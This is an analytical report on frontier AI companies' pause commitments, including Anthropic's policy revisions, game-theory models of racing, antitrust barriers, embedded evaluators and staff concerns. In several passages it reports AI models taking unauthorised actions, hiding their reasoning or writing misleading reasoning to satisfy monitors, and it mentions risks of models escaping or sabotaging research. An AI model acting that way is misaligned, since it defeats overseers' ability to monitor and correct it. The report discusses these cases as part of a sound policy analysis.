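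In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them, so it can easily keep this promise by setting them high.

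### How competition entered the text

In 2023 Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It said it would consider substantially loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI project that was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then it would first consult governments.

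Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. Under the revised policy, it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Google DeepMind added a similar condition to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in February 2025. It wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some safeguards do society little good unless everyone applies them.

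OpenAI followed in April 2025. It wrote of its *Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI said it would have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

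All three companies argue that a safeguard achieves little if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. This is fairly convincing for misuse, because a criminal who can already use one company's unprotected model gains little from another's. It is less convincing for loss of control, because every additional model that might escape or sabotage research adds risk.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

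In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The next major version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the more demanding industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

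| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back | Its capabilities outrun its safety procedures | It has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards, and its own safety falls short |
| What ends the delay | The required safeguards are in place | A strong enough safety argument, matching its rivals' safeguards, or loss of the lead |
| How rivals' behaviour counts | Their risks do not excuse Anthropic's | A careless rival can release Anthropic from the commitment |
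| Preparation for higher risks | Plans and finances that could support a pause | Public safety goals that are "not hard commitments" |

Anthropic left some promises to delay in place. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it promises to delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

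These conditions do not cover the most likely situation. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and only one of the rivals is careful. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards, so neither promise requires it to wait. It also does not have to wait if the evidence about its competitors is uncertain, because both promises apply only when that evidence is clear or strong. In 2023, Anthropic needed to know only about its own models and safeguards to tell whether it had to pause.

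Under the policy's working test, a model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests that this threshold may be close, though the models probably didn't cause all of the speed-up.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

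Anthropic's main reason was that the overall risk depends on every developer. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) also described three practical problems when it announced the new policy. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended. Second, governments had acted slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company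 might be unable to meet the highest safety requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

The ambiguity of the tests is a good reason to change how Anthropic judges risk, but a weaker reason to drop the pause, because the company had been handling doubtful cases by adding safeguards as a precaution. The difficulty of the highest requirements is an odder reason to drop it, since Anthropic had promised in 2023 to stop if it could not meet its requirements. Anthropic says that in 2023 it had hoped governments would be helping by the time models became that dangerous.

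Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit, and openly withdrawing a promise is more honest than making it meaningless. The company also took on new duties, including publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and getting outside review of some of those reports. These duties help outsiders see the danger but do not oblige the company to stop.

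An executive explained the change more bluntly to TIME, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not free himself and steer towards the Sirens when their song made him want to.

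Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments from any lab worthless. He also asks why other companies should make a promise that Anthropic could not. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, describes a vicious cycle in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, in which looser commitments speed up AI development and the faster pace gives every company more reason to loosen its commitments again.

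Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on what it had said about changing the policy. From the beginning, it reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. But in 2023 it also said it expected most changes to be incremental. It described substantial loosening only as an emergency measure, and a competitive market is not that kind of emergency. Anthropic therefore probably kept to its formal rules but disappointed people who had reasonably relied on the promise, perhaps including employees who joined because of it.

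Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. Its website lists four more versions between February and July 2026.

### Whether a threshold has ever caused a pause

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022, before it had any written policy, and chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid accelerating AI progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic's restraint was real, but it was not tied to a threshold, and the argument for it weakened once a rival had released a comparable product.

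The 2023 policy faced its first serious test in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, it judged that ASL-2 safeguards were still enough, but saw a substantial chance that its next model would need ASL-3. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests about weapons and stronger protection for the model's weights. Anthropic added them because it could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold, though it had not established that it was.

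Anthropic did not pause, because the safeguards were ready. It says the policy pushed it to develop better filters, since staff knew the company could not launch a model without them. If that is right, the prospect of a delay was enough to get better filters built. But the only evidence is Anthropic's own account, and a company selling a model with advanced biological knowledge would have had other reasons to build such filters.

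The clearest case of a threshold slowing development came in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of the Critical threshold in its framework. OpenAI did not use its clause about competitors.

Even so, the framework may not fully explain OpenAI's caution with Astra, since the company had already stopped some training after the attack on Hugging Face and would probably have been cautious anyway. But the written rule specified what to do about a danger OpenAI had not yet confirmed, and the company followed it despite some disadvantage to itself. There is no comparable case for the Seoul commitments. No signatory appears to have abandoned a model because it could not keep the risks below its threshold.

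### Broken, rewritten or never triggered

The clearest breach on record is minor. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished one set of tests three days later than its schedule allowed. That month it also lengthened the interval between tests of post-training improvements from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It dropped the fixed sixfold margin as well, because the science of testing could not support such a precise figure.

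Anthropic has more often changed a requirement shortly before it would have applied. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. On 31 March 2025 it withdrew that promise, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. It released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards less than two months later.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before that release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer required the company to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders, or against any insider working for a foreign state. Previously, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that criminals seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a released model than to steal its weights, and that few employees were capable of such a theft.

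Both changes may have been right. Anthropic was learning how to write these rules, and a company that never corrected a bad rule would be no safer. But a reader who checks only whether Anthropic met its standard in May 2025 will miss that the company had just made the standard easier to meet. In 2026 Anthropic again changed its rules before it had to meet them, this time on a larger scale. It withdrew its promise to pause, writing that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

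Some promises provide no evidence either way because their conditions have never arisen, including OpenAI's promise to assist a rival and the Seoul promise not to build a model at all. It can also be hard to tell whether a condition has arisen. Anthropic was unsure whether its models had exceeded some thresholds, and outsiders had less evidence. If a company sincerely interprets an ambiguous result to mean that no pause is required, it will believe it kept its promise, but others may conclude that it didn't.

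### Studies of compliance

Independent researchers have graded how well companies keep their commitments in general, but these grades do not cover promises to pause. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023. They wrote a detailed rubric and gave points for conduct the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. For securing model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

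A company that scores zero may have security measures that it keeps secret, but the public cannot tell whether it does. This matters for pauses because inadequate protection of model weights was one of the conditions for stopping training under Anthropic's 2023 policy.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, grades companies' safety practices more broadly. Its July 2026 index uses public data and information from the companies to grade nine of them in six areas, including safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic came first with a C+ and led in five areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and no company received an A in any area.

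In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. As with the promise to pause, the companies lifted a restriction they had placed on themselves. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the French company Mistral objected that the index's grading penalises developers who publish their models' weights and let customers add their own controls.

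These grades reward good practice, so they are a poor guide to whether a company keeps its promises. A company could do well without promising anything, or fail despite keeping every weak promise it made. To measure compliance with promises to pause, researchers would have to list each commitment with its exact wording and date, use confidential test results to establish whether its condition had been met, and record what the company did next. Anthropic's 2026 policy provides for an outside review roughly once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether it should have stopped.

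### The statement against Anthropic

Critics raised the February change again just before Anthropic began selling shares to the public. On 18 November, the day before trading began, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and public support even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

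Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that CAIS criticized the loss of Anthropic's unilateral pause commitments. CAIS also accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills and of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

The signers include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Geoffrey Irving and Nate Soares also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said the signers disagreed about almost everything but were all alarmed by a company that had persuaded itself the world would benefit if it won. Some signers run or have founded other AI companies, so they may gain if Anthropic's reputation suffers.

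The word "quietly" does not fairly describe the February change, which Anthropic announced with a long explanation and a list of differences from earlier versions. It fits the May 2025 narrowing of the security standard somewhat better, though Anthropic published that change too. Anthropic used the pause commitment to set itself apart from its rivals and then gave it up because of them, and this underlying charge does not depend on secrecy.

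In its defence, Anthropic says it influences the industry by succeeding. A spokesperson said the company had tried to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", so that companies would compete on safety (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Its share prospectus also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so it is hard to argue that Anthropic hid the danger from them. In October, Amodei had already answered similar criticism by listing costly decisions, including the four-month delay of Mythos and the refusal to serve companies under Chinese control (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

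Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement four months after the institute ranked Anthropic first for safety. The two judgments are compatible because the top grade in the institute's index was only a C+. Mowshowitz (2026) made much the same point in October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

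Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced its pause in releasing new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause was meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. That is close to the condition under which Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause. But outsiders had been told of that condition in advance, and they learned of the 2026 pause only after Anthropic had decided on it.

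## Can competing companies pause together, and could anyone check?

Competing companies could pause together if each would rather stop than race once its rivals had stopped, and if each could see that the others had stopped. Several chief executives say they would prefer to stop if their rivals did, but companies can hide much of their progress from one another. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work for its own reasons, with no known agreement between them. US competition law makes an agreement to pause risky, and evaluators inside the companies have only begun to provide the checks it would need.

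### When racing pays

Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both paused. Trust is not enough to sustain a pause in that case, because each company would gain by breaking the agreement, so they also need a penalty for breaking it. An assurance game is easier to solve. Each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and races only if it expects the other to race, so the companies mainly need to trust each other.

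The danger of racing determines which game the companies are playing. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100 (the numbers are invented). They get 50 each if both pause or both race. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Any racing also risks a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows one company's average payoff, including that risk.

| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Company's choice | Payoff if rival pauses | Payoff if rival races |
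|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pause | 50 | 18 |
| 10% | Race | 72 | 45 |
| 50% | Pause | 50 | 10 |
| 50% | Race | 40 | 25 |

If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, a company gets more by racing, whatever its rival does. But each company gets only 45 if both race, compared with 50 if both pause, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is 50 percent, a company does better to pause when its rival pauses, so they are in an assurance game. The change comes at 37.5 percent, where a company gets 50 against a paused rival whether it races or pauses.

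Fear of disaster gives a company no reason to hold back when its rival is already racing. The company faces the same danger whether or not it joins in, so it does better by racing even if disaster is 99 percent likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of the race to artificial general intelligence, where the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. This result depends on the assumption that one company's restraint leaves the danger unchanged. If two racing companies are more dangerous than one, or if the rival might respond by slowing down, restraint has some value.

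*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes that second objection. It presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and replies that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and that the benefits of racing may be smaller than they seem. In the table's terms, a company that races at the lower risk should expect 45 instead of 72, less than it would get from a joint pause.

Some executives describe preferences that fit an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Such statements are weak evidence of their actual preferences, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals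 to believe it was willing to stop.

### More rivals and more information

Competition can lead even cautious developers to take large risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
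2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions cost speed.
3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures the teams' enmity, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

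Each team then chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. If the teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader cuts its safety to Δ/e, just enough to stay ahead, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, it would choose a safety level of 0.3 and accept a 70 percent chance of disaster.

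Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

More rivals make disaster more likely throughout the table. More enmity does too, except when there are only two teams and neither knows its own or the other's capability. The risk then stays at zero. At other values of μ, more rivals can make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

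Surprisingly, the teams in this model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. They are usually less safe when they know everyone's capabilities than when they know only their own. But they choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to one another, as companies must be able to do for a joint pause to work. The result is therefore limited evidence against using outside evaluators, who would reveal how far each company has got.

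Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that keep developing until each decides to stop for good. If each company immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point. The first to stop at that point knows that its rival will notice and, at that level of danger, will also prefer to stop. If each takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster is certain. Learning promptly that a rival has stopped can therefore help end a race, even though knowing how strong the rival is can make the race more dangerous.

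Whether two companies stop also depends on how strongly each suspects that the other would never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both always race to disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race. If it is weak, two reasonable companies almost always stop. Better monitoring can backfire at moderate levels of trust, because each company then has less to lose by waiting for the other to stop first.

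### Pacing without a contract

Real companies can slow down and speed up again, as they do in a second model by the same economists. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company's capabilities exceed what that knowledge can handle. A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β. The outcome depends on the disaster rate λ that the companies would face by racing:

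- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), they race, and permanent pacing cannot last.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can sustain itself.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can sustain itself and permanent racing cannot.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.9, both companies would be better off pacing. But if the rival is determined to race, a leader that slows down until the rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, while a leader that races throughout earns 0.3448. That 1.5 percent difference is enough to keep both companies racing.

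The companies can both pace without a contract, because each expects that if it races, the other will start racing too. Faster safety research also helps, because a company that paces can then develop almost as fast as one that races. If g rises to 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

This solution is unattractive to a company that is ahead. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader holds back while the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. In 2026, that would mean Anthropic giving up its lead before its rivals slowed down.

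The model covers only two companies, and they agree about the danger. Companies that disagree would weigh pausing against racing differently. If Amodei thinks the risk is high and Mark Zuckerberg thinks it is low, Anthropic may be willing to pause whenever Meta does, while Meta prefers to race regardless. Better monitoring would not change Meta's preference, but new evidence about the danger might.

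### The arithmetic of pausing alone

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley argues against one company stopping alone. He assumes that things go well with probability 0.80 if the careful company keeps leading and 0.60 if it leaves the race to others. These figures are illustrative. He chose the first to fit Amodei's repeated estimates of a roughly 15 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and offered no evidence for the second.

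Now suppose that stopping persuades all the others to slow down with probability p, and that things go well with probability 0.95 after a joint slowdown. Stopping is the better choice if:

0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) > 0.80

This is true when p is above 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57. The required chance depends heavily on the other numbers, all of them guesses:

| Chance things go well if it keeps leading | If it stops and nobody follows | If everyone slows | Chance of persuading others that justifies stopping |
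|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 95% | Above 57% |
| 80% | 70% | 95% | Above 40% |
| 80% | 60% | 85% | Above 80% |
| 80% | 79% | 95% | Above 6% |

The last row could describe a short pause that the company can abandon if nobody follows. Such a pause gives up little safety, so even a small chance of persuading others justifies it. However, a short pause is less likely to persuade anyone, and the company may be tempted to end it if rivals haven't responded after a few weeks. Dearnaley's argument is much stronger against leaving the race permanently than against trying a pause first.

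A company's decision to pause depends as much on its opinion of itself as on its opinion of its rivals. Another commenter guessed that Amodei puts the risk below 1 percent if Anthropic builds superintelligence first. At that level of confidence, stopping would not be justified even if the others were certain to join, because in this example a joint slowdown is less safe than Anthropic getting there first. A company should therefore be wary of relying on its own estimate of how much safer it is, especially since each of its rivals may have made the same estimate about itself.

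### A pause as a signal

Rivals can learn something from a pause that they cannot learn from an essay, provided that a company intending to race would not have paused. That depends on how much the company gives up by pausing, so rivals learn little from a delay that would have happened anyway and more from one that loses the company customers or its lead.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic argued in June 2026 that one company stopping alone would change who was in front without creating the wider deliberation the world needs. Anthropic also warned that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries in his September essay, quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead,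 and that if they slowed any further, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

He accepts some signals. His "Race to the Top" relies on rivals copying what Anthropic does, and the company's 14-day waiting period is a small example for them to follow. He objects to a signal so large that sending it would mean losing the lead.

The AI Futures Project thinks the larger signal is worth sending. Under Lifland's plan, the United States would pause now and then negotiate with China. If the talks failed, it would resume development and try to slow China down. The option to resume limits the downside of pausing.

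Lifland and Amodei agree that the US lead is limited, but they disagree about whether it could be used to get a deal with China. Lifland would use up part of it to persuade China to negotiate, because he thinks domestic caution alone cannot make the risk very small. Amodei hopes careful development can do so, which gives him less reason to risk the lead on a negotiation. The pauses of 2026 do not settle this, because they were short and partial, and Berkowitz reported that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

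A third view is that the United States has more room to pause than either side assumes. *America First* contends that only one country can produce a frontier model, and that the supposed need for global coordination rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake it. Dearnaley suggests that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder to train on their models' outputs. If Chinese developers rely on copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. But they could still catch up to the paused models, and a long pause would give them time to become less dependent on American ones.

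Agreements with China could also start with something easier than a pause. Amodei's September essay ranks several possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thinks the most feasible is a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country its deterrent. Inspectors could count missiles, but measuring how fast a laboratory is improving its models would be much more difficult.

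### How rivals and governments responded

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, and three rivals endorsed it within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX had taken over the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", although he had not joined the industry's earlier calls to slow down. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

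Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. This was a bigger sacrifice than a message of support, but it did not slow the development of any model. In a later post, he wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

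David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know their appeals were a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. OpenAI's pause later that month and Anthropic's delay in November partly met this challenge. Both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

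Anthropic had also stopped some work before the September essay, despite its August claim that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on 2 September that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. It probably overlapped with OpenAI's pause, but each company was responding to its own models' behaviour, so the overlap does not show that one pause encouraged the other.

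Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to reveal a training pause, so Google, Meta and SpaceX had announced none by early September. It is unclear whether any of them, or any Chinese developer, has paused since. The endorsements from Hassabis and Musk are therefore much better evidence of what the two men wanted others to hear than of what their companies would give up.

ABC News listed US President Donald Trump's opposition among the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, along with profit and global competition. Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The White House did not want to lose its edge over China, and a slowdown also threatened a great deal of wealth. Axios estimated in July that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI.

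The administration has been more open to monitoring. Amodei writes that the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* advocated industry-wide steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. He also welcomed its steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Both measures could give companies and governments some of the information a joint pause would require, though neither limits how fast anyone develops AI.

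### The antitrust obstacle

A company can pause alone without permission, but an agreement with its competitors to pause might break section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few types as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for the agreement. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

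*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer pause when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models. Felstead, a researcher in antitrust law, compares several arrangements, some based on this proposal.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
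| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still holds back the others |
| The companies sign a joint agreement to pause | High, because a court might treat it as illegal per se |
| A law requires companies to stop at set thresholds | Low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Firm commitments, notices to competitors, verification and penalties make a pause credible, but they also increase the legal risk because they would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. In September, state legislators asked the laboratories for a jointly negotiated framework with independent verification, which would be close to the riskiest arrangement.

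The companies could argue that they were protecting the public, but that may not be enough. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would make engineering worse and endanger safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. But even a company that expected to win in court might avoid an agreement that exposed it to years of litigation and the risk of triple damages.

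The government could permit a pause in two ways. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have been reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, could explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. That would reduce the risk of a federal case, but would not bind state attorneys general. A statute would give companies more protection. If Congress adopted Amodei's proposal to block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities, companies could stop together by complying, though the pause would no longer be voluntary.

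Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is right about measures a company can take alone, including a pause. Antitrust law is a more serious obstacle to a binding agreement that no company will train beyond a certain point. The self-sustaining pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe might avoid this problem, because each company would choose its own speed after seeing what the others did, but each would need reliable information about the others.

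### What embedded evaluators can see

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would be outside assessors with offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

Anthropic has already given access to evaluators from three organisations, including METR. OpenAI committed to similar access in September, after Altman called the proposal a "great idea".

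Evaluators with this access can see what outsiders cannot, such as unreleased models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when companies learn of each other's progress only once a product appears. Suppose safety knowledge advances at half the companies' top speed and rivals learn of new capabilities six months late. A company that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example of an evaluator that could shorten the delay.

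However, an evaluator's knowledge helps rivals only if it reaches them. METR could see a lot when it studied the speed of Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Companies have good reasons to keep their methods secret, but in a joint pause, evaluators might only need to confirm every week or two that a company had not started a named type of training, without publishing its methods. They would have to be free to report a breach immediately, without the company's approval.

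Evaluators also depend on what staff show them and on their own ability to interpret it. A small team cannot follow thousands of experiments, many of them run by AI agents. If the company can end the team's access, the team may hesitate to accuse it. Government backing would help with that, and Amodei has asked for a legal requirement.

### What computing records can show

A large pretraining run keeps a very large group of chips working together for weeks, so someone with complete records of a company's chips should be able to tell whether one is under way. With records of each job's size, duration, owner and code, like those Dean and Larsen propose for enforcing a compute cap, an evaluator could check whether a run had stopped and what replaced it.

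A company with 100,000 chips might normally use 40,000 for pretraining, 30,000 for post-training, 20,000 for serving customers and 10,000 for experiments. If it announces a pause in pretraining and its records then show 70,000 chips on post-training, it has kept its promise but moved all 40,000 pretraining chips to another way of improving its models. If the records instead show 60,000 chips serving customers, it has probably given up much more progress. A public statement that pretraining has stopped would be true in both cases.

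The records show less about why a job is running. The same experiment might test a model's honesty and make it more useful, and small experiments leave no distinctive pattern. Chips rented under another company's name might not appear in the records, so an evaluator would also need to see contracts and payments. A pause that included Chinese developers would be much harder to check than one among a few American laboratories, because companies in other countries would have to grant comparable access.

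### How a company could fake a pause

The simplest deception is to relabel the work. A company could continue training on large amounts of text and call it post-training, or describe capabilities research as safety research. To catch this, an evaluator would have to compare the code, data and resulting models with those from before the pause. Because a company can rename a stage of training, an agreement should define the paused work by what it does, for example as any training that improves a model's prediction of new text by more than a set amount.

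A company could also announce a pause during a normal gap between training runs. Every job in its records would be honestly labelled, and the evaluator would find no forbidden training, because the company had not planned any. Commenters raised this suspicion about Anthropic's delay in November, and inspecting its chips in December could not settle it without earlier plans showing what the company would otherwise have done.

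Evaluators who are already inside the company could collect its training schedule every few months, before anyone had proposed a pause, and later measure the delay against it. A company that expected this might list every run six weeks earlier than it could begin, then take credit for postponing it. Evaluators could look for this by checking whether the chips, data and code would have been ready on the planned date.

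## Can employees bring about a pause, and does their support last?

Employees have changed what AI companies do when they were numerous and hard to replace, and agreed on a specific demand, but none are known to have forced a pause in frontier training. Many people at OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development in 2026, but mostly in ways that required little sacrifice, and nobody has measured how many would give up pay, shares or a job for it. Employees also matter because, until evaluators are established inside the companies, the public depends on staff for much of what it learns about unreleased models.

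### What staff told Axios in November

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the monitors.

People inside and outside the companies were debating several responses:

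- keeping future frontier models for internal use only
- keeping the models inside but selling narrower products based on them, for example for science or mathematics
- training no new models at all.

Only the last of these would pause development. Under the other two, a company could still use its best model to build the next one, so an employee who opposes a release may be content for research to continue at full speed.

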